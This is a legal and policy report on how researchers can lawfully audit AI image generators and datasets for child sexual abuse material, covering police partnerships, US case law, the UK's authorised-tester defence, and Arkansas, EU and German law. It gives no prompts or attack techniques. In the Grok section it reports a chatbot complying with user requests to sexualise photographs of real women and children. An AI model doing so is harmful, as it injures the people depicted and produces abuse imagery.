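Researchers in Brazil minimise contact with abuse images by using them only in the final test. In *Minimizing Risk Through Minimizing Model-Data Interaction*, Coelho, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) recommend first asking the police which features help them recognise such images. The researchers then choose a lawful task that involves one of those features, and develop and compare methods on public data. The police then test the finished model on real abuse images, and what they learn guides the next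 project.

Coelho and colleagues chose to have their model recognise types of room, because abuse images seldom show public places and police had told researchers that the surroundings can be informative. The police evaluated the model on real abuse images, but it was not trained on them, so it cannot leak them.

These partnerships have also produced some of the missing evidence on whether results with stand-ins hold for real material. *Leveraging self-supervised learning for scene classification in child sexual abuse imagery*, by Valois and colleagues, describes a model that recognised types of room with an average accuracy of 71.6% across the types. When Brazilian police helped test it on abuse images, the researchers found notable differences between those images and public datasets. In the Polish study, extra training on adult pornography alone made the classifier less accurate on the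 hotline's images. Both findings concern detectors, but they give auditors good reason to distrust any test that used only lawful material.

### Working inside a police partnership

Monash University and the Australian Federal Police run a joint laboratory, AiLECS (AI for Law Enforcement and Community Safety). In *PDQ & TMK + PDQF* (2019), its researchers tested Meta's perceptual hashes for images and videos on files from recent investigations. In a joint laboratory, people with the technical skills work continuously with people who have legal access to the material, so they do not have to negotiate a new agreement for each study.

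AiLECS was set up to develop ethical uses of machine learning for the police, especially to identify harmful material. Auditing a company's image generator would be different work, though the partners have come close to it. Kale and colleagues mention a project by the two institutions to alter photographs so that AI tools cannot easily misuse them. They point out that properly testing this protection on children's pictures would mean trying to generate the abusive image, which only a police partner could do.

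In the UK, the Metropolitan Police hosts a laboratory for testing software on images from CAID. Harrison (2023) describes the procedure in *Online child sexual abuse and exploitation (OCSAE) innovation lab*. The Home Office identifies a problem police forces have and invites proposals from recognised suppliers. If a realistic test requires abuse images, laboratory staff load the product onto a computer system with no connection to public networks or other police systems. The supplier's staff may help install and test it under police supervision, but they have no access to the images. An officer checks anything the software produces before it leaves the laboratory.

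An auditor could follow much the same security rules but could not easily use the laboratory itself, because it evaluates products that the police might adopt, and the Home Office decides which problems it works on.

### Supervised viewing in American criminal cases

US law already lets some private individuals examine CSAM under supervision. Since 2006, section 3509(m) of title 18 of the U.S. Code has required the government or the court to keep any CSAM that is evidence in a federal criminal case. The defence cannot have a copy as long as the government makes the material "reasonably available", which means that the accused, their lawyer and any expert they want to call have "ample opportunity" to examine it at a government facility.

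Defence lawyers complain that this makes their work slower and more expensive. An expert may have to travel, work during office hours and bring equipment, and may worry that investigators will learn about the defence's strategy from the files she opens. Most courts have still upheld the rule. But in *United States v. Knellinger* (2007), a federal trial judge in Virginia found that the defence's experts did not have ample opportunity to do their analysis at the government's facility, and ordered the government to provide a copy.

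The rule shows that Congress accepts access by outsiders when there is a good enough reason and the government keeps control of the images. The rule would be easy to adapt for checking a sample of flagged training images. But an auditor would need a similar guarantee of adequate time and equipment, because an auditor who works by invitation can only ask her host for better access, while a defendant can complain to a judge.

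Supervised viewing would be harder to adapt for testing generators. Section 3509(m) deals with images that already exist, and nothing in it allows an expert to make new ones. A large model may also need more computing power than a police facility has.

### When an auditor becomes the government's agent

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people from unreasonable searches by the government. It does not restrict private individuals who act on their own, so the police can usually use what such a person finds and hands over. But if the government directed or encouraged the search, a court may treat the searcher as a government agent. Prosecutors may then be unable to use the evidence if nobody obtained a warrant. An auditor who works too closely with the police could therefore help an offender escape conviction.

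In *United States v. Ackerman* (2016), AOL's software matched one of four images attached to an email with a known abuse image. AOL forwarded the email to NCMEC without opening it, and an NCMEC analyst opened the email and all four attachments. The Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the analyst had carried out a government search, because NCMEC was a governmental body or at least the government's agent. It based this partly on the special powers and duties Congress had given NCMEC. Courts later let prosecutors use the evidence because NCMEC had acted in good faith under the law as it was then understood. If a contractor opened users' private files for NCMEC, defendants might now argue that this was also a government search.

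In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states, limited what police may do with a hash match. Google's software found that four of Wilson's email attachments matched images that Google employees had previously classified as CSAM. Nobody at Google or NCMEC opened the attachments, but a police officer did so without a warrant. The court held that this was an unlawful search because the officer learned more than Google's software had revealed, and it overturned Wilson's conviction. The Fifth and Sixth Circuits had earlier allowed police to open files in similar circumstances.

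An auditor who compares hashes without opening any files reduces her own legal risk, but under *Wilson* the police may then need a warrant to look at what she found. This usually only delays them, since a reliable hash match is good grounds for a warrant.

Neither case should matter much for an audit of images from the public web, because people rarely have a constitutional right to privacy in pictures they have posted openly. The danger is greater if an auditor examines material that users consider private, such as photographs they have uploaded to an image editor or adapters they have not shared. She should make sure that the police do not choose whose files she searches. She might still need the police to hold the images, so the partnership agreement should keep that role separate from choosing what to search.

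### What the auditor gives up

Hotlines and police have their own duties and will not always want to answer an auditor's question. A police force, for example, may prefer a tool that finds offenders to a study that embarrasses a developer. The IWF gets money from internet service providers, software makers and other companies, so an auditor could end up relying on a hotline partly funded by the company she is auditing. There is no evidence here that funders have influenced the IWF's judgments, but the auditor should disclose the connection.

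Staff time is also scarce. At the end of 2024, the IWF's team for CAID images had 11 graders and five quality checkers, and had assessed and hashed 2,883,015 images and videos since starting in 2020. If the team had been that size for five full years, each grader would have handled about 240 files per working day. At that rate, one grader would need about two months to get through the 9,750 flagged files in the earlier dataset scan example.

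A random sample of about 370 files would usually be enough to estimate the share of illegal images to within five percentage points, and would take one grader less than two days. But some of the files outside the sample might show a child whom the police have not yet identified.

Partners also limit what researchers can publish. Laranjeira and colleagues worked with a Brazilian police collection of just over 2,000 images, some of them lawful, and released only combined statistics. They withheld the numerical features that software extracts from each picture, because someone might use them to generate similar images. At the UK police laboratory, a report on each evaluation goes to the supplier, the police and the Home Office as appropriate, but the published procedure does not guarantee that it will be made public. Before the work starts, an auditor should get written agreement that she can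 publish her results, including any that the partner or developer dislikes.

Other researchers can rarely check what she publishes. There is no standard test collection, so each team uses whatever its local police or hotline has, and the collections can differ greatly. In the Polish one, only 3% of the people marked in the images were boys, which leaves little material for testing whether a classifier works for them. The people in the Brazilian collection were overwhelmingly light-skinned, although most reported victims of child sexual abuse in Brazil are black or brown girls. A score of 90% from one collection therefore can't be compared directly with a score of 85% from another.

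Auditors could reduce this problem by publishing their code and asking hotlines in two or three countries to run it. The images would stay where they are, and outsiders could see whether the results agreed. A second team could also ask the original hotline to repeat the test. Both options would take more of the hotlines' time, so they make the most sense for tests that companies or regulators intend to rely on.

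### The people who look at the images

Looking at CSAM can cause lasting psychological harm. Kale and colleagues list trauma and post-traumatic stress disorder among the risks, and add that red teaming is itself demanding. A tester has to think about what an offender would ask for as well as look at the results. Coelho and colleagues describe a mental health crisis in police units that investigate child abuse. They did not want to ask officers to label more images for their research.

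A partnership protects the auditor mainly by having hotline or police staff view the images instead. An audit plan should therefore count the images those staff will have to open, and reduce that number where possible. Hash matching and sampling help, and software can remove duplicates before anyone looks. Some review tools blur pictures until the viewer needs more detail, though a person's age may be hard to judge from a blurred face.

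Researchers still know little about how well such measures work for red teamers. Kale and colleagues explain that a good study would need AI companies and the firms that supply their testers to cooperate, which they may have little reason to do. Automated red teaming would expose fewer people to the material, but it may miss the new methods that offenders keep finding.

The UK police laboratory vets its staff and monitors their welfare for as long as they work there. An auditor who expects to view images should have similar support, including a way to stop without damaging her career. A university may find that hard to provide for a project lasting only a few months, in which case it would do better to leave the viewing to a partner with trained staff.

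## How does the UK's defence for authorised testers work?

The UK plans to let people approved by the government test whether an AI system can produce CSAM, even if the test creates illegal images. Section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* gives ministers the power to create this defence, but until they do, auditors have no more protection than they had before the Act.

### From the Act to an authorisation

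Before an auditor can use the defence, a Secretary of State must still make regulations that create it, and both Houses of Parliament must approve a draft under section 252 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*. A Secretary of State must then authorise the auditor, which does not require a vote in Parliament.

Section 111 sets no criteria for testers, so in principle any person or organisation could receive an authorisation. The UK Government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025), the press release that announced the plan, mentioned AI developers and charities such as the IWF. Lord Hanson, the Home Office minister who took the Bill through the House of Lords, told peers that the defence would support the work of the government's AI Security Institute, but neither he nor the press release mentioned universities.

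The defence will cover "technology testing activities", which means testing technology for one of two purposes:

- to investigate whether someone may have made or adapted it to create prohibited material, or to help create it
- to test whether anyone could use it to do so.

The first purpose fits a suspicious LoRA adapter, and the second fits a general-purpose image generator. The definition includes anything done "in connection with" a test, which should cover storing the images and classifying them afterwards. "Prohibited material" means anything that can give rise to an offence listed in section 112, so it includes some text as well as images.

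The definition fits audits of training data less well. A dataset is not obviously "technology", and an auditor scans it to find out what it contains rather than what it can create. She could argue that checking the data is part of testing the model that learned from it. But if the regulations do not cover this, she would be relying on an untested argument about a very serious offence.

### Which offences the defence can cover

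Section 112 lists offences separately for England and Wales, Scotland, and Northern Ireland. The table groups those for England and Wales by what an auditor might do.

| What the auditor does | Law that contains the offence |
|---|---|
| Generates, shows, shares or keeps a realistic indecent image of a child | Protection of Children Act 1978 and Criminal Justice Act 1988 |
| Keeps an abuse image that does not look like a photograph | Coroners and Justice Act 2009 |
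| Holds a model specialised for CSAM | Sexual Offences Act 2003, as amended in 2026 |
| Saves a chatbot's advice on how to abuse a child | Serious Crime Act 2015 |
| Creates, requests or shares an intimate image of an adult without consent | Sexual Offences Act 2003 |
| Keeps extreme pornography, or pornographic images of strangulation | Criminal Justice and Immigration Act 2008 |
| Publishes obscene material, or sends indecent material over a public network | Obscene Publications Act 1959 and Communications Act 2003 |

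The lists have gaps. According to Mai and colleagues, the 2026 Act also created an offence covering tools made to produce intimate images of adults without consent. Section 112 lists the offences of creating and sharing such images but not the one covering tools. An authorised tester who downloaded a "nudifying" program might therefore need a different defence for having it. The list for Northern Ireland contains no offence specifically about intimate images, and none of the lists includes terrorism or weapons offences.

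Ministers can add or remove offences through regulations, again with the approval of both Houses, so they could close these gaps without a new Act.

### How the power grew

The Bill contained a narrower power before November 2025. Clause 63(5) to (8) would have let the government authorise tests to investigate "CSA image-generators", the specialised tools that section 72 now covers. The government or someone named in the regulations would have carried out the tests.

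On 12 November 2025 the government proposed replacing that power with what became section 111. The amendment extended testing to any technology that might produce prohibited material, whatever its maker intended. This matters for auditors because the most widely used image generators are general-purpose products. In the text republished by the parliamentary debates website Parallel Parliament, the amendment's definitions are the same as those in the Act.

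The new power also covers more kinds of harm. Hanson (2025), in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*, told the opposition that it would extend to advice on grooming children, NCII and extreme pornography, which is realistic pornography that shows acts such as life-threatening violence. He justified adding NCII and extreme pornography on the grounds that developers faced legal obstacles to testing for them, as they did with CSAM, and so could not find out when their safeguards failed. He expected women and girls in particular to benefit.

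The case for a testing defence is stronger for extreme pornography than for NCII. An auditor can already test whether an image editor will undress adult volunteers in their photographs, because the offence of creating an intimate image depends on a lack of consent. Using volunteers would not make tests for CSAM or extreme pornography lawful. She might still need the defence for some NCII tests, such as finding out whether an editor has special protection for celebrities, who are unlikely to volunteer.

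### Why ministers choose the testers

Under the earlier clause, Parliament would have approved regulations that named any outside testers. The UK Government's *Crime and Policing Bill Supplementary Delegated Powers Memorandum*, which the Home Office wrote to justify the new powers, gives several reasons for leaving the choice to ministers:

- The testers may change over time, and a slow process could leave periods when nobody is able to test a new tool.
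- The conditions are likely to be technical, and AI changes too quickly to fix them in an Act.
- Choosing a tester and setting conditions is "essentially a contractual or regulatory process".

The Home Office accepted that Parliament should approve the regulations themselves, because they would create a defence to serious offences and might create new offences.

The argument about speed is reasonable, because testing a powerful new open model should not have to wait for votes in both Houses. But members of Parliament may have to approve the scheme without knowing who will use it, and section 111 does not require ministers to publish the names afterwards.

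### Conditions, suspension and fines

Under section 111, the regulations may let the government attach conditions to an authorisation, change them, and suspend or withdraw the authorisation. They may also introduce fees to recover the government's costs and create offences, punishable only by a fine, for testers who break the conditions. The section does not require any of these measures. In the Lords on 27 November 2025, Hanson promised "strict mandatory operational safeguards" (Hansard, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2025). The government has also said that a group of experts in AI and child safety will help design measures to protect data, prevent leaks and look after testers' wellbeing.

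It isn't yet clear what would happen to a tester who broke a condition. If the defence applies only to those who meet every condition, someone who stored test images on the wrong server could face a charge with a maximum sentence of ten years. If the defence still applies after a breach, the same person might only be fined or lose their authorisation. The Home Office seems to prefer the milder approach, at least for some breaches, since it justified the fine as a way to deal with authorised testers who fail "substantially" to comply with safety conditions.

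The choice would affect how testers behave. A researcher who finds that a colleague has copied an image to a laptop should report it immediately, but she is less likely to do so if they could both go to prison as a result.

Possessing CSAM is an offence for as long as the possession lasts, so an organisation whose authorisation was suspended could be breaking the law that same day because the test images were still on its server. The regulations could avoid this by allowing a short period to destroy the images or hand them to the police. They will also need to specify who must prove what in court, because section 111 does not.

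### Permission to test or a duty to test

Child-safety groups welcomed the plan but disagreed about whether it went far enough. Kerry Smith, the IWF's chief executive, said it "could be a vital step" towards making AI products safe before release. The National Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Children (NSPCC), a British charity, wanted the government to make testing compulsory. "To make a real difference for children, this cannot be optional," its policy manager Rani Govender said in the BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* (2025). The article does not quote any AI company, although the plan depends heavily on developers volunteering.

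The defence met no real opposition in the debate of 27 November. The Liberal Democrats supported the government's amendments. Lord Davies of Gower, for the Conservatives, supported the defence as long as ministers strictly controlled who could use it, and asked for more detail on how it would work. The Scottish government and Northern Ireland's Department of Justice had asked to be included.

Baroness Kidron, an independent peer and children's rights campaigner, proposed requiring online services, including generative AI systems, to assess whether people could use them to create CSAM, and to reduce that risk. Hanson replied that the Online Safety Act 2023 already required regulated services to deal with illegal content, and that a second set of duties would create legal uncertainty.

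A disagreement about which services that Act covers weakened Hanson's reply. He first said that the Act regulated all chatbots. When another peer asked for written confirmation, Hanson changed this to "the vast majority", and then to "many" of those that let users share content or search live websites. Viscount Colville gave the example of Replika, a companion chatbot whose users cannot share its output with one another through the service.

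Kidron tried again with a new amendment on 2 March 2026, a few weeks after people had used the Grok chatbot to create sexual deepfakes. The explanatory statement in the UK Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill* noted that the Bill banned models designed to create abuse images, but that people could still use general-purpose models to create them. The amendment would have required companies to assess their models for this risk and deal with any risk they found within 14 days. Companies outside the Online Safety Act would have answered to the National Crime Agency. Kidron described the government's defence for authorised testers as "permission, not obligation" (Hansard, *Crime and Policing Bill*, 2026).

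The government refused again. Hanson argued that the amendment would duplicate existing regulation, and that the police should spend their resources on protecting children and arresting offenders. He asked peers to support instead a government amendment on chatbots that he had published that day. Kidron answered that officials had been unable to confirm that it would cover image-generating models.

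The Conservatives asked who would judge a company's assessment of its own product, and what would happen if the assessment was superficial. This objection is fair, and it also applies to voluntary testing, because a developer could obtain an authorisation, run a few easy tests and announce that its model had passed.

The Act does not require anyone to use the testing defence. Ministers can amend the Online Safety Act to deal with illegal AI-generated content, and under section 249 they must report to Parliament on their progress by 31 December 2026, unless they publish draft regulations first. A duty to test directly for CSAM would be hard to enforce before the defence is working, because the government would be ordering companies to risk committing a crime. If developers still do not test once the defence is working, legal risk was probably not the main reason they held back.

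### The position in December 2026

The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* received Royal Assent on 29 April, and sections 111 and 112 came into force automatically two months later.

Mai and colleagues, several of whom work at the AI Security Institute, wrote in November that the government was still putting the defence into operation. Searches in early December found no draft regulations, public consultation or named tester. Some of this work may be happening in private, but Parliament would still have to approve the regulations before testing could begin.

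### A university group applies

Suppose four researchers at a university in Leeds want to find out whether a popular open image model can produce CSAM. They plan to run it on an offline computer in a locked room. The table shows how settled the law is for each stage of their project.

| Stage | What is already settled | What awaits the regulations |
|---|---|---|
| Applying | Section 111 does not exclude universities | How to apply, the criteria, and any right of appeal |
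| Downloading the model | Probably lawful without an authorisation, because nobody made the model for abuse | Nothing |
| Generating images | The test has a permitted purpose, and the main offences are on the list | The defence itself, and any limit on the number of images |
| Showing an image to a colleague | The offence is on the list | Whether every researcher needs to be named |
| Keeping the images | The offence is on the list | Storage rules and a date for destroying them |
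| Paying | Any fees must be for recovering the government's costs | Whether there is a fee, and how much |
| Publishing the results | Section 111 contains no rule | Whether the conditions restrict publication |

The researchers would have good reason to apply, because their test clearly falls within the second permitted purpose. But they would have to persuade a minister to trust them to run it. The Home Office has said the power is for organisations with a "legitimate need" to test, and the group might have to explain why the IWF or the AI Security Institute could not do the work instead. A fee could also be a greater obstacle for the university than for a large developer.

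The conditions will determine what the researchers can learn. If they have to stop at the first illegal image, they can show that the model can produce CSAM, but they can only roughly estimate how often it does. To be 95% confident that fewer than one request in 100 succeeds, they would need about 300 requests with no illegal images. A sensible condition might therefore limit the number of illegal images instead of the number of requests. The researchers could also have a classifier score each image and then delete it, but they would have to rely on the classifier despite its mistakes.

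Until the regulations exist, the group can prepare by testing the model with lawful stand-ins and setting up the secure computer. It should not generate any images before it is authorised, because nothing in section 111 suggests that an authorisation would apply to earlier tests.

### Testing a model against the developer's wishes

The government could authorise an auditor whom the developer does not want, because section 111 does not require the developer's consent. For an open model, authorisation may be all the auditor needs, because she can download it and test it on her own computer, and the developer has no practical way to stop her.

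An auditor can reach a closed model only through the developer's service. Section 111 gives her no right to an account and does not stop the developer from enforcing its terms of use. The defence also does not cover offences under the Computer Misuse Act 1990, so it would not protect her if she got past a technical barrier without permission. It applies only to criminal charges, so a person whose photograph she had used in a test could still sue her.

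Kidron's amendments would not have solved this problem, because they required companies to assess their own products and did not give outsiders access. The government could address it without a new law by encouraging developers to open their systems to authorised testers. But it could make the problem worse if the conditions of an authorisation required the developer's agreement, because a developer could then refuse an independent auditor and invite a friendlier one.

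### Models and colleagues abroad

Section 111 applies throughout the UK, but it can provide a defence only to the UK offences on the list. The developer's location does not matter, so if the Leeds researchers download a model and run it in Leeds, they are in the same position whether it is American, Chinese or British.

The legal risk depends heavily on where the images go. If a group with British authorisation sends an image to a colleague in Boston, the authorisation might protect the sender in Britain, but it would not protect the colleague from US charges of receiving and possessing the image. Letting the colleague view it remotely would be no safer.

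Renting computing power abroad could have a similar effect. If the group used a cloud service with computers in Virginia, the images would exist in the United States, and the researchers might be committing offences there even if they never left Leeds. The cloud company could also detect the images and report the group to NCMEC. The safest arrangement is to keep the model, the images and everyone who sees them in the UK.

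An American developer could use the same arrangement. It could apply for authorisation for a team in London, send the model there, and have the team report only how often the safeguards failed and which kinds of request got through. Engineers in California could then fix the model without receiving the images, although they could not lawfully repeat the test.

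## What protection exists or is proposed in the United States and the European Union?

When Mai and colleagues reviewed US federal law in November 2026, it had no exemption for testing whether an AI system can produce CSAM. The EU largely leaves such exemptions to its member states. Arkansas and Germany have exceptions that could cover some testing, but an auditor working without the agreement of the developer or the authorities could not safely rely on either.

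### The Arkansas exception

In April 2025 Arkansas extended its CSAM offences to AI-generated images that an ordinary person would take for pictures of a real child. The same law, Arkansas General Assembly's *House Bill 1877* (2025), added an exception for "adversarial testing" to two offences, which between them cover making, sharing, possessing and viewing CSAM. The exception protects an "interactive computer service" if the images come from testing that meets these conditions:

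- it takes place in a controlled environment
- an AI developer collaborates in it
- the testers act in good faith to prevent, detect or reduce the risk of AI systems generating CSAM
- nobody does it for personal or exploitative purposes.

This is an exemption, not a defence.

The term "interactive computer service" comes from federal law, where it means a service that gives multiple users access to a computer server. A company that runs an image generator online would probably qualify. A university might too, because the federal definition mentions systems run by educational institutions, but a freelance auditor probably would not. The Arkansas law also leaves unclear whether a company's exemption protects the employee or contractor who types the prompts.

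The exception requires the developer's collaboration, which is a serious obstacle to independent audits. An auditor who downloads an open model and tests it against the developer's wishes cannot use the exception, however careful she is. The exception also covers only computer-generated images, so it does not protect someone who finds real photographs of abuse in a training dataset.

Arkansas may not be the only state with an exception for testing. Mithani (2025), in *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, refers to "some states" with such exceptions but gives only Arkansas as an example. Mai and colleagues list no state exemptions, overlooking the Arkansas law.

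State laws on AI tools can also affect testers. According to Mai and colleagues, Texas forbids developing or distributing an AI system with the sole intent of producing CSAM, so someone who adapts a model to study its safeguards should be safe. A Minnesota law forbids the owner of a website or software from letting users "nudify" a picture of an identifiable person, whatever the service's purpose. An auditor who showed that a company's image editor would do this might also show that the company had broken the law. Companies therefore have a reason to test their own products but also to keep auditors out.

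### Why a state exception does not stop federal charges

A state cannot create an exception to a federal law. Suppose a developer in Little Rock generates 20 realistic images in a test that meets every condition in the Arkansas law. State prosecutors could not charge the people who ran the test under the two offences, but federal prosecutors could still charge them with producing obscene images under section 1466A.

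Federal officials have offered testers little reassurance. According to AEI's *Generative AI and Child Sexual Abuse Material*, when the Justice Department announced the arrest of Steven Anderegg, the head of its Criminal Division said it would "not hesitate to hold accountable" people who possess, produce or distribute AI-generated CSAM. She was talking about an alleged offender, but a cautious company lawyer would notice that she made no exception for testing.

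### Pfefferkorn's proposals

Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford University and a former technology lawyer, wants Congress to create a narrow safe harbor for AI auditing that involves prohibited material. In *The Policy Implications of Grok's 'Mass Digital Undressing Spree'* (Hendrix, 2026), she said that some employees feared going to prison for doing their jobs, and that companies worried about prosecution and bad publicity.

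Pfefferkorn's evidence comes from a study she carried out with colleagues at Stanford. Stanford's *New Report on AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* concluded that legal risk was hindering red teaming for child sexual abuse material at mainstream AI companies. The researchers interviewed 52 people, but only eight worked for online platforms, including AI companies (Pfefferkorn, 2025, *Addressing AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*). They could not get an interview with any firm that sells red teaming. The study is good evidence that some companies fear the legal risk, but it cannot show how much testing that fear prevents.

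Thorn's experience supports her argument. David Rust-Smith, an engineer at the nonprofit, told Mithani that Thorn would do more red teaming if it could, but holds back because it is unclear which parts of the work are legally risky. Because Thorn works on child safety, it has little reason to use the law as an excuse for testing less.

Industry guidance doesn't resolve the difficulty. Tech Coalition's *How Red Teaming Can Help Reduce Child Safety Risks in Generative AI* advises companies to imitate how offenders misuse systems "while remaining within applicable legal boundaries", but a fully realistic test of an image generator would cross those boundaries. Anthropic told Mithani that its in-house experts red team for child sexual exploitation material, but did not describe how.

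Pfefferkorn told Mithani that a narrow federal law would do the most good. A quicker step would be a public "comfort letter" from the Justice Department, similar to its 2022 policy on good-faith hacking. The president could also issue an executive order, or companies could make private agreements with the department, though she thinks those agreements would not work on a large scale.

Like the hacking policy, a letter or an executive order would be easy to withdraw. President Trump revoked President Biden's executive orders on AI within days of taking office. The risk of withdrawal is a particular problem for CSAM because federal law sets no time limit for bringing charges under sections 2252 and 2252A. A researcher who ran a test under one administration's letter could in theory face charges many years later under another. She could argue that it was unfair to prosecute her after she relied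 on an official promise, and courts sometimes accept such arguments.

Like the hacking policy, the letter would also leave testers open to state charges and civil claims. An Act of Congress could close both gaps, but only if it expressly limited civil claims and overrode state law. Without that override, a tester outside Arkansas could have federal protection and still face state charges. The Act would also need to cover both section 1466A and the main CSAM offences.

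Offenders might pose as safety researchers to exploit a safe harbor. Pfefferkorn suggested to Mithani that Congress could reduce this risk by protecting only a company's employees and contractors. That would exclude many independent auditors, such as a university team studying a model without the developer's agreement. She may be open to broader protection, since she said in a television interview that both AI researchers and developers needed protection (Landers, Cuevas and Craig, *Musk's Grok AI faces more scrutiny after generating sexual deepfake images*).

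She thinks a short bill like the REPORT Act would be a good model. The Senate passed that Act by unanimous consent and the House by voice vote. But a testing bill could meet more resistance. She has heard the objection in Congress that making red teaming safer would "just" help big technology companies that deserve punishment.

### Grok and the question of will

A scandal over Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, brought these proposals wider attention in the winter of 2025–26. On Christmas Eve, Musk announced that Grok could now edit images and video. In *There's One Easy Solution to the A.I. Porn Problem*, a New York Times article, Pfefferkorn (2026) reports that users asked Grok to alter photographs of real women and children to show them in bikinis or less, and that it often complied. Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines blocked Grok, and Britain and Canada opened investigations.

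The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including 23,000 of children. *Synthetic Abuse, Real Consequences*, published by NAAG, the US association of state attorneys general, describes the 23,000 as CSAM, but the estimate does not establish that, because a sexualised picture of a child is not always illegal. The estimate may also be too high. *Asking Grok to delete fake nudes may force victims to sue* points out that the group did not examine users' prompts and could not tell whether a picture was already sexual before Grok edited it. The New York Times estimated that, over a slightly different period, 1.8 million of 4.4 million generated images sexualised adults or children.

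Pfefferkorn argued that companies should test their models rigorously before such things happen, but that the law deters them. Newser's *Child Pornography Laws Have a Major Flaw* (2026) reported that she called for immediate hearings in Congress and a safe harbor for responsible testing. She compared the delay to the government's slowness in protecting security researchers, whom it protected only after serious attacks by Russian hackers.

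Critics can reply that a company with poor safeguards may not want to improve them. The Pixel Envy blog post about her article, *Adequate Red Teaming of A.I. Models Requires Better Policy*, agrees that the law should change but doubts that xAI wants a much safer model, since an "unfiltered" chatbot is part of what it sells.

The case of Grok provides good evidence for this reply. Pfefferkorn told Hendrix that people who trained the chatbot had described seeing many requests for AI-generated CSAM months before the scandal. Pfefferkorn also contrasts xAI's slow response with its swift action the previous summer, when Grok began calling itself "MechaHitler". xAI could have tested much of the harmful behaviour lawfully. For example, it did not need a safe harbor to test whether Grok would depict an adult volunteer in a bikini without checking that she had agreed.

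Grok is therefore a weak example of the law preventing a company from testing, and Thorn is a better one. But the scandal shows a problem with protecting only employees and contractors. A company that does not want to know what its model can do will not hire anyone to find out, so a safe harbor limited to people the company chooses would be least useful at the companies that most need outside scrutiny.

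### Bills in Congress

The PROACTIV AI Data Act, which Senators John Cornyn and Andy Kim introduced in 2025, would encourage developers to screen their training datasets for CSAM, using voluntary guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and would give them limited protection from liability. This could help a company that scans its own data, as Amazon did. It would not cover tests of what a finished model can generate, and it is aimed at developers, not outside auditors.

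Bills on the most advanced AI models could make outside evaluation more common without reducing evaluators' legal risk. On 19 November 2026, three House members published an outline of the SAFE AI Act (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The bill would require developers to adopt safety frameworks and report incidents, and Representative Celeste Maloy said it "brings in an outside set of eyes to check their work". The announcement does not mention protecting outside evaluators from criminal charges.

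If the final bill, like the current text, contains no exception to section 1466A, an evaluator who generates CSAM while checking a company's safeguards would be in the same legal position as before, because a legal requirement to evaluate a model does not by itself create an exception. The sponsors are still asking experts for advice on the text, so they could add one.

Supporters of mandatory audits have not always asked for legal protection for auditors. In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other advocacy groups wrote to the Senate that audits of AI models must be mandatory and independent. Their letter also recommends protecting whistleblowers, but does not discuss the legal risks to auditors. The letter is mainly about catastrophic risk, not child sexual abuse material (CSAM).

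### What the EU leaves to its members

The EU's 2011 directive on CSAM offences sets minimum standards that each member state must put into its own law. It requires states to punish people who intentionally produce, obtain, possess or share CSAM "without right". According to the preamble, this wording allows states to create a defence for material with a medical, scientific or similar purpose, but the directive does not require them to do so.

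In February 2024 the European Commission proposed a new version of the directive that would cover AI-generated material more clearly. It would also protect organisations that act in the public interest against child sexual abuse, if national authorities have authorised them to handle CSAM. The Commission had hotlines in mind, and although an auditing group might qualify, the proposal is better suited to organisations that analyse reported images than to those that generate new ones.

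In June 2025 the European Parliament voted to add an offence covering AI systems designed or adapted primarily for child sexual abuse. An auditor could commit such an offence by collecting specialised adapters, which would make an exception for testers more important.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, offers outside evaluators a different kind of protection. Developers of the most advanced models can sign it to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Those that sign its safety chapter promise to give a suitable number of independent evaluators free access to their models, and not to retaliate, legally or technically, against evaluators who test in good faith and publish what they find. To be protected, evaluators must meet conditions such as not deliberately disrupting the service or misusing people's data.

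These promises are close to the two safe harbors that Longpre and colleagues requested in 2024. But a company's promise does not change national criminal law, so French law would still apply to an evaluator who generated CSAM in Paris. CSAM is also not one of the four risks that every signatory to the Code's safety chapter must assess. Those are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

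### How German law treats providers and researchers

Much can depend on the member state, and Germany is an example. For *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers*, Mojica-Hanke, Goger and colleagues (2026) asked two cybercrime prosecutors and two legal scholars to assess hypothetical cases in which someone uses an AI model to generate CSAM. The prosecutors and the scholars worked separately and then resolved their disagreements.

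Under one interpretation of German criminal law, a user who requests an illegal image from an AI model is the main offender, but the person responsible for the model could be guilty of aiding the crime. German criminal law punishes individuals, not companies, so that person might be an independent developer, a company's legal representative or a researcher who published the model. Aiding requires intent, which can include foreseeing that people will misuse the model and accepting that risk.

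A ban on CSAM in the terms of use does not remove the provider's liability, and prosecutors could use it to show that the provider foresaw the danger. Hosting the model abroad does not guarantee protection from prosecution either, because Germany can prosecute foreigners for CSAM offences committed entirely in other countries.

Up-to-date safeguards help more, but a provider needs to have them in place when each user gets access. For a downloadable model, this means the date of download, not publication. An auditor who permanently archives a modified model so that others can check her results could therefore face a growing risk as its safeguards become outdated. Responsibility also falls mainly on whoever last modified the model.

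The study recommends red teaming as one way for providers to reduce their liability. But a tester who successfully prompts a model for CSAM is also a user who has requested it, and so could be prosecuted.

Section 184b(5) of the German Criminal Code may solve part of this problem. It exempts people who obtain or possess CSAM, or give it to a particular person, if they do so solely to carry out one of the following lawfully:

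- a task of the state
- a task under an agreement with a competent public authority
- an official or professional duty.

An agreement with an authority would give an auditor the most certainty, because she could arrange it before starting. It would work somewhat like the authorisation planned in the UK. But the exemption does not mention AI testing, and a court would have to accept that generating a realistic image for a test counts as obtaining it.

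Relying on professional duty alone would be riskier. In 2010 a court in Karlsruhe convicted Jörg Tauss, a former member of the German parliament, who said he had obtained abuse images to investigate how offenders traded them. The court did not accept that this was part of his parliamentary work and gave him a 15-month suspended sentence. A university researcher with a written assignment would have a better argument, but would be safer with the authorities' agreement as well.

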